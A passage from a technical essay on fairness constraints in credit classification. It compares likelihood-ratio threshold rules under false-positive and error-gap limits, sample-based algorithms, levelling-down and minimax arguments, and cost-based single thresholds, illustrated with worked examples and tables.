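- in group a, accept if L_a(x) > k₁ d_a / (r_a − k₂),
- in group b, accept if L_b(x) > k₁ d_b / (r_b + k₂).

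Without a gap limit, k₂ is zero and both thresholds correspond to the same probability of repaying. Adding a gap limit makes k₂ positive, so group a needs a higher probability and group b a lower one.

The proof follows the same lines as for one limit. Compare this rule φ* with any other rule φ that respects both limits. Applicant by applicant, φ* accepts wherever the gain exceeds the price and rejects wherever it falls short, so adding up gives

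TPR(φ*) − TPR(φ) ≥ k₁ · (FPR(φ*) − FPR(φ)) + k₂ · (gap(φ*) − gap(φ)) ≥ 0,

where the gap is TPR_a − TPR_b. Both brackets are zero or more because φ* uses up its limits.

Another argument also shows why the lender must decide by likelihood ratio within each group. For any TPR the lender wants in a group, a likelihood ratio threshold reaches it while accepting the fewest defaulters from that group. Any other rule with the same two TPRs uses more of the FPR allowance than necessary, so the lender only has to choose the two thresholds.

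### Why the two limits can always be met together

A lender that rejects everybody meets both limits, so some rule always satisfies them. But the lemma requires a rule that reaches both limits exactly with one threshold per group. Fan and colleagues prove that such a rule exists, using two curves on a graph whose axes are the two thresholds.

One curve contains all pairs of thresholds with an FPR of exactly α. It slopes downwards, because raising one group's threshold admits fewer defaulters from that group, so the other group's threshold must fall to keep the FPR at α. The second curve contains all pairs for which the groups' FNRs differ by exactly ε. It slopes upwards, because raising one group's threshold raises its FNR, and the other group's threshold must also rise to keep the difference at ε. The two curves must cross, and the pair of thresholds where they cross is the best rule.

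To see why they must, suppose the best rule without a gap limit leaves group b's FNR more than ε above group a's. If the lender moves along the first curve by raising a's threshold and lowering b's, it eventually rejects everyone in a or accepts everyone in b. In both cases b's FNR is no longer above a's, so the difference was exactly ε at some point along the way. If the best rule without a gap limit already keeps the gap within ε, no adjustment is necessary.

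The argument works only if likelihood ratios vary continuously, so that small changes in a threshold produce small changes in the rates. If there were only a few kinds of credit file, the lender would have to accept some applicants at random.

The resulting rule does not depend on the base rate. Suppose defaults become twice as common, but repayers and defaulters in each group look the same as before, and each group still makes up the same share of all repayers and of all defaulters. The same two thresholds are then still optimal.

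### The Gaussian example

Fan and colleagues illustrate the rule with a single measurement x. In group a it follows a bell curve centred on 0 for defaulters and on 4 for repayers, with a standard deviation of 1. In group b the centres are the same but the standard deviation is 3, so x separates the two classes much less well. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and both limits are 10%. The likelihood ratios are

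L_a(x) = exp(4x − 8) and L_b(x) = exp((4x − 8) / 9).

| Rule | Threshold in a | Threshold in b | FNR in a | FNR in b | Overall FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total errors | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Single cut-off, FPR limit only | 2.56 | 2.56 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 19.5% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio rule, FPR limit only | 2.08 | 2.73 | 2.8% | 33.6% | 18.2% | 10% |
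| Both limits | 3.20 | 2.53 | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% | 10% |

Fan and colleagues wrongly give the single cut-off of 2.56 as the best rule when only the FPR is limited. At x = 2.56 the likelihood ratio is 9.4 in group a but only 1.3 in group b, so the cut-off rejects applicants from a who are a much better risk than some it accepts from b. Under the lemma, the ratio at the threshold must be the same in both groups here, because all four kinds of applicant are equally common. That ratio is 1.38, which corresponds to thresholds of 2.08 for a and 2.73 for b, and it gives a lower overall FNR at the same FPR. The error does not affect the theorem or the combined rule, but it understates how much the gap limit raises the overall FNR, which is 8.0 points rather than 6.7.

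In the combined rule, the likelihood ratios at the two thresholds are about 122 and 1.27. An applicant from group a needs a 99% chance of repaying to get a loan, while an applicant from group b needs 56%. Without the gap limit, both would need 58%. The gap narrows mostly because group a's FNR rises from 3% to 21%, which is the main objection of those who would rather limit each group's FNR separately. Group b gains little because it was already using almost the whole FPR allowance. Under the likelihood ratio rule with only an FPR limit, the lender accepts just 1.9% of group a's defaulters, so being stricter with group a frees very little of the allowance for group b.

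The audit standard limits the FNR and leaves the lender to minimise the FPR, which changes who benefits. The lemma still applies, so the best rule has one likelihood ratio threshold per group. In the same example, with an overall FNR limit of 15%, the best rule without a gap limit has FNRs of 2.4% in group a and 27.6% in group b, and an FPR of 12.6%. A gap limit of 10 points changes the FNRs to 10% and 20% and raises the FPR to 15.7%. Group b gains what group a loses because the overall FNR stays at 15%, and the lender accepts more defaulters.

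### The rule with the fewest total errors

The same lemma gives a different answer if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible of either kind. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate rule that keeps the TPR gap within a limit. Statisticians call the most accurate possible rule Bayes-optimal. With no gap limit, it accepts anyone who is more likely than not to repay. With one, the required probability of repaying becomes

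m_a / (2m_a − t) in group a and m_b / (2m_b + t) in group b,

where m_a is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay, m_b is the same share for group b, and t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. A positive t favours group b.

In the Gaussian example, limiting the gap to 10 points sets the required probability at 77% in group a and 37% in group b. The FNRs are then 4.4% and 14.4%, far lower than under the combined rule, but the FPR is 20%. The cap on false positives therefore causes most of the combined rule's rejections. Unlike the combined rule, the most accurate rule also changes with the base rate.

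Zeng and colleagues prove that each further cut in the gap reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The combined rule follows the same pattern. In the Gaussian example, tightening the gap limit from 31 points to 20 raises the overall FNR by 3.3 points, going from 20 to 10 adds another 4.7, and going from 10 to zero adds another 5.0.

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision, which the law may forbid. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule for a lender that knows the groups in its past data but may not use them when it decides. The required probability then varies with the credit file, and it is lower for files typical of repayers in the disadvantaged group. Two applicants with identical files get the same decision, but the rule uses the file as a proxy for the group.

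### From known distributions to samples

These rules assume that the lender knows the distributions. Fan and colleagues offer two algorithms for a lender that has only past cases. Both may break the FPR limit with probability up to δ and the gap limit with probability up to γ. The simpler one works as follows.

1. Divide the records into four sets, the repayers and the defaulters of each group, and hold out half of each set. Train a scoring model on the rest.
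2. Apply the umbrella algorithm to the held-out defaulters of each group separately. The result is a floor for each group, which Fan and colleagues call a pivot. A threshold at or above the floor keeps that group's FPR within α with high probability.
3. Take the scores of the held-out repayers above the floor as candidate thresholds. For every pair of candidates, one from each group, estimate the probability that the true FNRs differ by more than ε.
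4. Discard the pairs for which this probability exceeds γ. From the rest, choose the pair that rejects the fewest held-out repayers.

Step 3 is the difficult one. If a lender simply used the i-th smallest of n repayers' scores as its threshold, the true FNR would follow a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. But the algorithm has already counted how many repayers score below the floor, and it has to take this into account. Call that number l. The FNR then has two parts,

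FNR = G + (1 − G) · B,

where G is the true share of repayers who score below the floor, and B is the share of the remaining repayers who score between the floor and the threshold. B follows a Beta distribution with parameters i − l and n − i + 1. The distribution of G is unknown, so the algorithm approximates it by a bell curve centred on l/n with variance (l/n)(1 − l/n)/n.

For example, suppose each group has 200 held-out repayers, 40 of whom score below the floor, and each group's candidate threshold is its 50th smallest score. Each FNR is then about 25%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true FNRs differ by more than 10 points with a probability of 2%, and by more than 5 points with a probability of 25%. At γ = 5%, the pair of thresholds is acceptable for a limit of 10 points but not 5.

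Fan and colleagues' programme has a stronger guarantee for its FPR limit than for its gap limit, which is the one it shares with the audit standard. By Theorem 2, the probability that the FPR exceeds α is at most δ if the lender uses δ/2 for each group in step 2. This holds exactly in finite samples, as long as each group has at least log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) held-out defaulters, which is 29 when α and δ are both 10%. The probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most γ plus an extra term that comes from the bell curve approximation. Fan and colleagues prove that this term shrinks to zero as the number of repayers grows, but they give no formula for it, so a lender cannot use the theorem to work out how many repayers are enough.

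The first algorithm is also stricter than the programme requires, because it keeps the FPR within α in each group rather than only overall. In the Gaussian example, the combined rule accepts 20% of group b's defaulters and almost none of group a's, which the algorithm would not allow. Even with unlimited data, the algorithm's overall FNR in this example would be about 43%, compared with 26% for the combined rule.

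### Several pairs of floors

The second algorithm lets one group's FPR rise if the other's falls. It applies the umbrella algorithm to the held-out defaulters of both groups together to set a common floor, then counts the defaulters below it. Any other pair of floors with the same total number of defaulters below them produces the same number of false positives in the held-out data. The algorithm starts at the common floor and checks the FNR gap. If group b's FNR is too high, it lowers b's floor past one defaulter and raises a's past one. It repeats this until the estimated probability of breaking the gap limit is at most γ.

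This rejects fewer repayers, but the guarantee for the FPR also becomes approximate. Two pairs of floors that make the same number of errors in the sample may have different true FPRs, so under Theorem 3 the lender aims for α − η, where η is a small safety margin. The probability that the FPR exceeds α is then at most δ plus four terms that shrink exponentially, but very slowly, as the number of defaulters grows. With a margin of 2 points and two groups of equal size, the lender would need about 700,000 held-out defaulters before the four terms added up to less than 5%. With a few thousand, they add up to more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Fan and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, the second algorithm's FNR approaches the lowest possible as the samples grow. For samples of ordinary size, the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

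For more than two groups, Fan and colleagues extend the first algorithm by limiting the largest gap between any two groups. If several attributes matter, they treat every combination as a group. Two sexes and five ethnic categories make 10 groups and 45 gaps, and each group needs its own held-out repayers and defaulters. In the simulation with three groups, the extended algorithm kept within both the FPR limit and the gap limit. But when those limits were 10% and 10 percentage points, it rejected 65% of the repayers, compared with 42% for the umbrella algorithm alone.

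### The simulation

Fan and colleagues compared their algorithms with two others on simulated data, running each setting 1,000 times. Each data set contained 1,200 repayers and 800 defaulters from each of two groups, with three measurements per person. The test sets were 100 times as large. They used logistic regression and set δ and γ to 5%.

FairBayes, one of the two rival methods, comes from earlier work by Zeng and others. It minimises total errors within a gap limit but has no FPR limit. The other, cost-sensitive learning, assigns a weight to each type of error and to the gap. Fan and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the lowest FNR within both limits on a separate sample of 20,000 cases. The table shows the results for an FPR limit of 10% and a gap limit of 10 points.

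| Method | Average FPR | Average FNR | Average gap (points) | Runs over FPR limit | Runs over gap limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of floors | 3.8% | 64.8% | 5.3 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Several pairs of floors | 8.1% | 49.2% | 4.4 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| FairBayes | 28.5% | 13.9% | 4.7 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 10.2% | 39.9% | 8.4 | 63.9% | 33.3% |

Both new algorithms met their targets, since 5.1% and 5.2% are within chance error of 5%. Across all settings, cost-sensitive learning exceeded the FPR limit in 64% to 88% of runs and the gap limit in 33% to 75%.

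The comparison makes the new algorithms look somewhat better than it should. FairBayes was not given an FPR limit, so it could hardly be expected to meet one. Cost-sensitive learning aimed at the limits with no safety margin, so frequent violations were to be expected. Most of its violations of the FPR limit were small, since its FPR averaged 10.2% and typically varied by less than a percentage point between runs. The simulation does show that complying reliably means rejecting more repayers. Even the better of the two new algorithms rejected 49% of them, 9 points more than cost-sensitive learning.

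### The Taiwanese credit card records

The real data cover 30,000 credit card clients (18,112 women and 11,888 men), and 6,636 of the clients defaulted. All of them already had a card, so the data include no rejected applicants, and "rejecting" a client here means predicting a default. Fan and colleagues trained a random forest on a third of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. They limited the FPR to 10% and the gap to 5 percentage points, and allowed a 10% probability of breaking either limit.

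| Method | Average FPR | Average FNR | Average gap (points) | Runs over FPR limit | Runs over gap limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 1.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Umbrella algorithm only | 8.8% | 70.1% | 5.0 | 11.6% | 45.6% |
| One pair of floors | 8.1% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Several pairs of floors | 8.8% | 70.1% | 2.5 | 11.7% | 4.7% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that both of their algorithms satisfy both limits, but the version with several pairs of floors broke the FPR limit in 11.7% of runs, more than the 10% allowed. Its approximations probably did not cause the excess, because the umbrella algorithm, whose guarantee is exact, broke the limit at almost the same rate. An FPR estimated from a test set with about 4,400 defaulters has some error, which can make a compliant classifier appear to exceed the limit.

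The rejections are a greater concern. To keep the FPR below 10%, the lender has to turn away about 70% of the clients who would not default. The gap limit adds almost no rejections, since the umbrella algorithm alone rejects just as many. Out of 1,000 clients, the ordinary random forest accepts about 734 good payers and 140 defaulters, while the version with several pairs of floors accepts 233 good payers and 19 defaulters. Under an audit standard with an FNR limit of 10% and a gap limit of 5 points, the ordinary random forest would pass on its average figures, and both of Fan and colleagues' classifiers would fail by a wide margin.

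On the third data set, the Adult census records, the guarantee raised the average FNR only slightly. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. The limits were 10% for the FPR and 15 points for the gap, with an allowed violation rate of 15%. An ordinary neural network met both limits on average, but it exceeded the FPR limit in 22% of runs and the gap limit in 33%. The version with several pairs of floors reduced these violation rates to 15.2% and 10.3%, while the average FNR rose from 42.6% to 42.8%.

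### An exact guarantee for the gap

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives an exact guarantee for the gap alone. Its algorithm also starts from a finished scoring model and takes its thresholds from the sorted scores of each group's repayers. It does not set a floor first, so the true FNR at each threshold follows a Beta distribution and no bell curve approximation is needed. The algorithm can therefore calculate the probability that the gap exceeds ε for any pair of ranks fixed in advance, however the data are distributed. It keeps the pairs for which this probability is small enough and picks the one with the lowest estimated total error.

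The best-looking pair of thresholds may look best only by chance. To allow for this, Li and colleagues divide the permitted probability by the number of candidate pairs. They also require each group to have at least log(δ/2) / log(1 − ε) repayers, where ε is the gap limit and δ is the probability allowed for a single pair. The minimum is 72 when ε is 5 points and δ is 5%. This guarantees only that some pair qualifies. The pairs certain to qualify have both thresholds at the very top or the very bottom of the repayers' scores, so the lender rejects or accepts nearly everyone. If a lender with 72 repayers per group instead set each threshold at the group's seventh-lowest score, for an FNR of about 10%, the true rates would differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time.

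In a simulation with 1,000 cases and a gap limit of 8 points, FaiREE kept the gap below 7.3 points in 95% of runs, compared with 26.5 points for FairBayes. FaiREE was less accurate, at 62.1% against 66.3%. On the Adult records, with a limit of 7 points, FaiREE kept the gap below 6.5 points in 95% of runs and was only 0.2 points less accurate than FairBayes.

Fan and colleagues object that FaiREE does not control the FPR. This is a serious omission for a bank worried about defaults, but the audit standard sets no FPR limit. Both of its clauses concern only repayers, so a lender could use the same Beta distributions to meet both. Suppose two equally large groups each have 500 held-out repayers. The lender decides in advance to set each group's cutoff at the 65th-lowest score among its held-out repayers, and accepts every applicant who scores above their own group's cutoff. There is then about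 a 3% chance that the overall FNR exceeds 15%, and about a 2% chance that the gap between the groups' true positive rates exceeds 5 percentage points. Another pair of ranks, one for each group, might let the lender accept fewer defaulters, but if it chose the pair after looking at the defaulters' scores, it would need a stricter allowance like the one Li and colleagues use.

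## The case for a false negative limit in each group instead of equality

A lender that accepts every applicant meets both clauses of the audit standard. With β = 10%, a lender can also meet them by ignoring the applications and accepting nine applicants in ten by lottery, which gives every group an FNR of 10% and a gap of zero. A certificate for β = 10% would therefore not show that the system can tell repayers from defaulters.

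A cap on the FPR solves this problem. A lottery that accepts a share q of applicants accepts the same share of repayers and of defaulters, so its FNR is 1 − q and its FPR is q. Because these rates add up to 1, no lottery can meet both an FNR limit of β and an FPR cap of α when α + β is below 1.

The FNR limit also has to be achievable. In Fan and colleagues' Gaussian example, one measurement separates repayers from defaulters well in group a and poorly in group b. With an overall FPR cap of 10%, group b's FNR cannot fall below 31.1%, even if the lender rejects everyone in group a and uses the whole false positive allowance on group b. A regulator that wants an FNR of at most 10% in both groups has to permit an overall FPR of about 24%.

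*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) closes the same loophole differently. The developer minimises the total number of errors while keeping each group's FNR under a limit, so accepting everyone is no longer the best solution. This works for someone building a classifier. An audit standard needs the FPR cap instead, because an auditor can measure an FPR but would struggle to establish that a lender could not have made fewer errors.

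### Overall limits, group limits and gaps

A standard can limit the overall FNR, each group's FNR, or the gap between groups.

If every group's FNR is at most β, no two groups' rates can differ by more than β. A gap limit of ε therefore has an effect only if ε is smaller than β. For example, the customary tolerance of about 20% that Fan and colleagues mention would have no effect if each group's limit were 15%.

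An overall limit of 10% would let a lender reject every repayer in a group that makes up a tenth of them, and adding a gap limit prevents this. Write F for the small group's FNR and p for its share of all positives. Every other group's FNR must be at least F − ε, so

β ≥ pF + (1 − p)(F − ε), which gives F ≤ β + (1 − p)ε.

With β = 10%, ε = 5 points and p = 10%, the small group's FNR can be at most 14.5%.

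A regulator could give the small group the same protection by limiting every group's FNR to 14.5% and dropping the gap clause. The two standards would still treat some systems differently. Suppose a lender rejects 1% of the repayers in group A and 9% of those in group B. It meets a 10% limit in each group but fails a 5-point gap limit. The cheapest way to meet the gap limit may be to reject another 3% of A's repayers, which would help no one in B.

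### When equality makes no difference

Whether equality has this effect depends on what the lender is trying to minimise. Suppose it wants as few false positives as possible and must keep the FNRs equal (ε = 0) and no higher than β. If the common FNR is below β, the lender can raise both thresholds and exclude more defaulters, so it stops only when both FNRs reach β. Each group's threshold is then the β-quantile of its own repayers' scores, the score that a share β of them fall below. (This assumes that the scores rank applicants by likelihood ratio within each group.)

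If the lender faces only a false negative limit for each group, the same reasoning applies to each group separately. The lender chooses the same thresholds with or without an equality requirement, so adding one does not make it worse off. The outcome changes if the lender wants the fewest errors of both kinds, as the Gaussian example shows.

| Requirement | Lender minimises | FNR in a | FNR in b | FPR in a | FPR in b |
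|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FNR ≤ 10% | false positives | 1.9% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 33.6% |
| Each group's FNR ≤ 10% | false positives | 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 47.9% |
| Each group's FNR ≤ 10% | total errors | 2.3% | 10% | 2.3% | 47.9% |
| Equal FNRs, at most 10% | total errors | 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 47.9% |

In the last two rows, equality makes the lender reject another 77 of every 1,000 repayers in group a, while repayers in group b gain nothing. The lender could instead lower group b's FNR to 2.3%, but it would then accept 75% of group b's defaulters.

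Protecting group b is expensive for the lender even without equality. When the lender accepts 90% of the repayers and 48% of the defaulters in group b, about 35% of the people it accepts from that group default. A per-group limit does not remove this cost, but it lets the lender avoid making group a worse off as well.

### Levelling down

The levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, usually credited to Derek Parfit, is that reducing inequality is no improvement if it makes the better-off worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) raise this objection against most statistical fairness criteria in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise the share of missed cancers by missing more of them in the group it currently serves better. A developer who asks only for a small gap and high accuracy will get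 whichever change reduces accuracy less, whether that is improving results for the worse-off group or worsening them for the other. If the system already does as well as it can for the worse-off group, closing the gap means harming the other group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, in which a regulator decides what performance is acceptable and requires it for every group. A minimum TPR in each group applies the standard's first clause, the limit on false negatives, to each group separately. A developer can comply only by improving results for the groups that fall short.

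The Gaussian example shows how much the two approaches can differ when the lender also has an overall FPR cap of 10%. In each row, the lender minimises the overall FNR within its limits.

| Additional requirement | FNR in a | FNR in b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 33.6% |
| Each group's FNR ≤ 33% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Each group's FNR ≤ 32% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Gap ≤ 10 points | 21.2% | 31.2% |
| Equal FNRs | 31.2% | 31.2% |

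If each group has 1,000 repayers, the gap limit makes the lender reject 184 more of them in group a so that it can accept 24 more in group b. A false negative limit of 32% in each group gives group b two thirds of that benefit, and the lender rejects only 36 more repayers in group a. The gap limit is not strictly levelling down here, since group b gains something, but group a loses nearly eight loans for each one that group b gains.

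The audit standard's FNR limit is a partial safeguard, because it restricts how far the lender can raise the better-off group's FNR. In the earlier table, where the limit was 10%, the lender could raise group a's FNR to 10% to achieve equality, but no higher. A requirement that only limits the gap between groups sets no maximum for either group's FNR.

Meta agreed to such a requirement in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The company must keep the mix of people who see a housing ad close to the mix of people eligible to see it. For example, the difference by estimated race must be below 10% for 81% of ads shown at least 1,000 times. The settlement sets no minimum for how many people an ad reaches. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction by running 36 pairs of identical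 ads, one with the correction and one without. In all 18 tests on race, the difference was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average. The researchers examined six pairs for a hair-product ad in detail, and in four of them both groups had lost viewers.

Meta's correction met the target in these tests, but fewer people saw the ads, which is what critics of gap limits predict. The evidence is thin, since the tests covered only six pairs with a budget of $20 per ad, and the settlement concerns audiences, not error rates. The loss was also avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues divided each ad's budget between the groups themselves, the ads reached more people in every group than under Meta's correction. They suggest adding a rule that the number of times people see an ad must not fall.

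### Baselines and the price of levelling up

Recent work turns that suggestion into a general condition that no group may end up worse off than before. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) requires groups to do equally well, as long as none does worse than it would have without any fairness requirement. (The printed condition says "better off" where the argument requires "worse off".) *Yielding Fairness* (2026) studies ranking systems that block some candidates, and considers only changes that do not raise any group's level of objections.

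A baseline rules out levelling down, but it can also rule out any help for the worse-off group. In the Gaussian example with a 10% cap on the FPR, the first row of the table already has the lowest possible overall FNR. Lowering group b's FNR would therefore raise group a's, so a condition that stops a's FNR from rising above 2.8% leaves b's at 33.6%. To bring b's FNR within 10 points of a's without changing a's, the lender would have to let the overall FPR rise from 10% to 22%.

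*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in environmental policy. The policy that minimised the disparity between poorer and richer groups gave the richer group less than it could have had. When the researchers guaranteed that group what it would receive from the best overall policy at a 20% budget, a fair policy needed a budget of at least 30%. When they based the guarantee on a 50% budget, it needed at least 60%. Levelling up is possible in cases like these with a larger budget, but a standard that combines a baseline with a fixed budget may achieve nothing.

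### Minimax fairness

A per-group limit requires the regulator to choose a number. Minimax fairness avoids this by minimising the error of whichever group has the highest error. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) add Pareto efficiency, a condition from economics that excludes a classifier if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They describe a classifier that meets this condition as doing "no unnecessary harm".

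Martinez and colleagues prove that the minimax classifier is at least as good for every group as any classifier with equal error rates. If a classifier gives every group an error rate of e, then e is also the rate of its worst-off group. The minimax classifier has the lowest possible rate for the worst-off group, so none of its groups can have a rate above e. Diana and colleagues use this result to criticise equality. They note that one can build the best equal-error classifier by finding the minimax classifier and then deliberately making more errors in the groups with lower error rates until all the rates match.

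But "at least as good" allows the two classifiers to be the same. Martinez and colleagues also prove that if some classifier is both Pareto-efficient and equal across groups, it is the minimax classifier. The Gaussian example with an FPR cap of 10% is such a case. The two groups share one allowance of false positives, so rejecting more people in group a always leaves a little more of it for group b. Under the minimax rule, this continues until both FNRs are 31.2%, which is harsher on group a than the 10-point gap limit. Anyone who thinks that 24 acceptances in one group do not justify 184 rejections in the other should therefore prefer a fixed limit per group to the minimax rule.

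The result is different if the groups have no shared allowance. According to *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for fairness criteria, existing minimax methods treat each combination of group and true outcome as a separate group. Lending to a and b would then involve four groups, and accepting everybody would no longer be a solution, since the defaulters' error rate would be 100%. In the Gaussian example, the highest of the four error rates cannot be lower than 25.2%, the rate for both repayers and defaulters in b when its threshold is 2. The lender cannot reduce b's error rates by changing its decisions in a, so it can keep a's error rates at 2.3%.

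Diana and colleagues train minimax classifiers through a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner fits a model to weighted data, and the regulator raises the weights of groups with high error rates. The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each decision. With two groups, about 3,500 rounds guarantee a worst-group error within one percentage point of the optimum. Their version for false negatives, which keeps every group's false negative rate under a fixed limit, needs about 250 billion rounds for the same precision, by their formula. Both figures are worst cases and assume that the learner finds the best model every time, which no efficient method can do for classification.

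Unlike separate thresholds, minimax training can protect overlapping groups, such as women and older women, and does not require the lender to know an applicant's group when it decides. But it may achieve little with very flexible models. A model that makes no errors on its training cases has none left to reduce in any group, so minimax training leaves it unchanged.

### What egalitarians reply

A limit on false negatives in each group can still allow a large gap between groups. If the limit is 20%, a lender that rejects 1% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 20% of those in group B would pass, although a creditworthy member of B is twenty times as likely to be refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones, about whether a person gets what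 they are due. A per-group limit addresses non-comparative complaints, but not the comparative complaint of someone in B who asks why A's applicants do so much better.

Most egalitarians also escape the simplest form of the levelling-down objection. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that this form is aimed at people who value only equality, whereas most egalitarians also care how well off people are. They can say that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Gustafsson argues that the objection still limits how much weight they can give to equality, at least on one measure of inequality.

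As a rough calculation, suppose a regulator judges the lender by adding the overall FNR to w times the gap between groups, and prefers a lower total. If the two groups have the same number of repayers, rejecting another 1% of group a's repayers raises the overall FNR by half a point and narrows the gap by one point. This is pure levelling down, and a regulator that opposes it must set w at 0.5 or less. In the Gaussian example, the 10-point gap limit raises the overall FNR by 8.0 points and narrows the gap by 20.8 points, which lowers the total only if w is above 0.39. The regulator can therefore support the gap limit and oppose pure levelling down only if w is between 0.39 and 0.5.

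Some economists count a smaller gap between groups' errors as a gain in itself. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the set of models that no other model beats on both groups' errors and the gap. A model that is worse for both groups than some alternative can still belong to this set if its gap is smaller. In their linear prediction models, however, the equal-error model lies between the best model for one group and the best for the other under mild conditions. Moving towards equality then helps one group and hurts the other, which raises the question of how much loss is acceptable.

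According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone have suggested a test for that. A model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without "unreasonably compromising" predictions for advantaged groups. If group b were the disadvantaged group in the Gaussian example, the gap limit would be hard to defend on this test, but the 33% limit, under which group a loses less than one point, would be easy to defend. The test supports neither a fixed gap nor a fixed minimum, and an auditor would have to decide what is unreasonable before applying it.

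Another reply draws on *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, in which Castro and Loi argue that fairness in the philosopher John Broome's sense requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group averages do not provide. They are criticising equality between groups, but their objection applies equally to minimum rates. A group can have an FNR of 10% because every creditworthy member has a 10% chance of rejection, or because the model rejects the same tenth of those members every time.

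### When places are scarce

The case for equality is strongest where people compete for the same thing. If applicants in groups A and B want to buy the same houses, each loan to someone in A raises prices for the people in B whom the lender refused. Those people are then better off if fewer people in A get loans, even if they still get none themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may be justified for scarce or rivalrous goods, which one person can have only if another goes without.

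A fixed number of places also makes a strict FNR limit impossible. If 200 people merit one of 100 places, at least half of them must miss out, and the decision-maker can only choose how to divide the places. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that equal opportunity then coincides with minimax fairness, which makes the worst-off group as successful as possible. This holds when the groups have equal base rates, the decision-maker uses every place, each group can benefit from more places, and the set of possible rules is rich enough. Under these conditions, critics of equality cannot offer minimax fairness as a better alternative.

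They also show that equality can be very wasteful when the model has better information about one group than the other. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for 100 places, and 100 in each group merit one. The model identifies the deserving applicants in group A perfectly but has no information about who is deserving in group B, so it can only choose among B's applicants at random.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Deserving applicants who get a place |
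|---|---|---|---|
| Most deserving applicants | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Equal opportunity gives 91 places to the group in which the model cannot predict who is deserving, and 82 of them go to undeserving people. The loss grows without limit as deserving applicants and places both become rarer. With ten deserving applicants in each group and ten places, the unconstrained rule finds 50 times as many deserving people as equal opportunity does.

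Proportional fairness, the last rule in the table, maximises the product of the two groups' success rates. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from using it is bounded. They also propose a weaker form of equal opportunity, which compares the number of deserving people placed in each group with the number the group could have placed if it had received every place. Group A could have placed 100 and group B about 10, so giving each group 50 places lets both reach half of their maximum. A minimum TPR of 5% in each group would produce the same division. No regulator would guess that number in advance, because it depends on how many places there are and how well the model identifies deserving people in each group.

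## The case for one decision threshold instead of equal error rates

Auditors who limit error rates judge a lender by how many people of a given kind it gets wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that this is the wrong measure and that a lender should estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can, then treat people of equal risk alike. If two applicants each have an 80% chance of repaying, both get the loan or neither does, whatever groups they belong to. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a longer work with the same title.

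### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose the lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $3,000 when one defaults. An applicant who repays with probability r is worth 1,000r − 3,000(1 − r) dollars on average, which is positive if r is above 75%. In general the lender should accept anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds

t = c / (b + c),

where b is the gain from accepting a positive and c is the loss from accepting a negative. The same reasoning works in medicine. If treating diabetes early is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2%.

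The formula does not depend on the applicant's group or on how many people have each score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) builds the second point into its model of a decision-maker. A change in the mix of applicants is therefore no reason to move the threshold.

The argument is strongest in cases like diabetes screening, where the patient who is inconvenienced by the test also gets the benefit. One threshold is then best for each patient and for patients overall, and any other rule gives some patients a decision that is worse for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend this to lending, because borrowers who default pay fees and damage their credit records. But they concede that the threshold that suits a bank may not suit society. Someone must also decide how bad each kind of error is, and supporters of fixed error limits say nobody can do this objectively.

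### Infra-marginality

Suppose the lender with the 75% threshold has only two kinds of applicant, those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 50% chance. In both groups, it accepts only the applicants with a 90% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 50% chance of repaying | 200 | 600 |
| Would repay | 820 | 660 |
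| Would repay, accepted | 720 | 360 |
| TPR | 87.8% | 54.5% |
| FPR | 44.4% | 11.8% |

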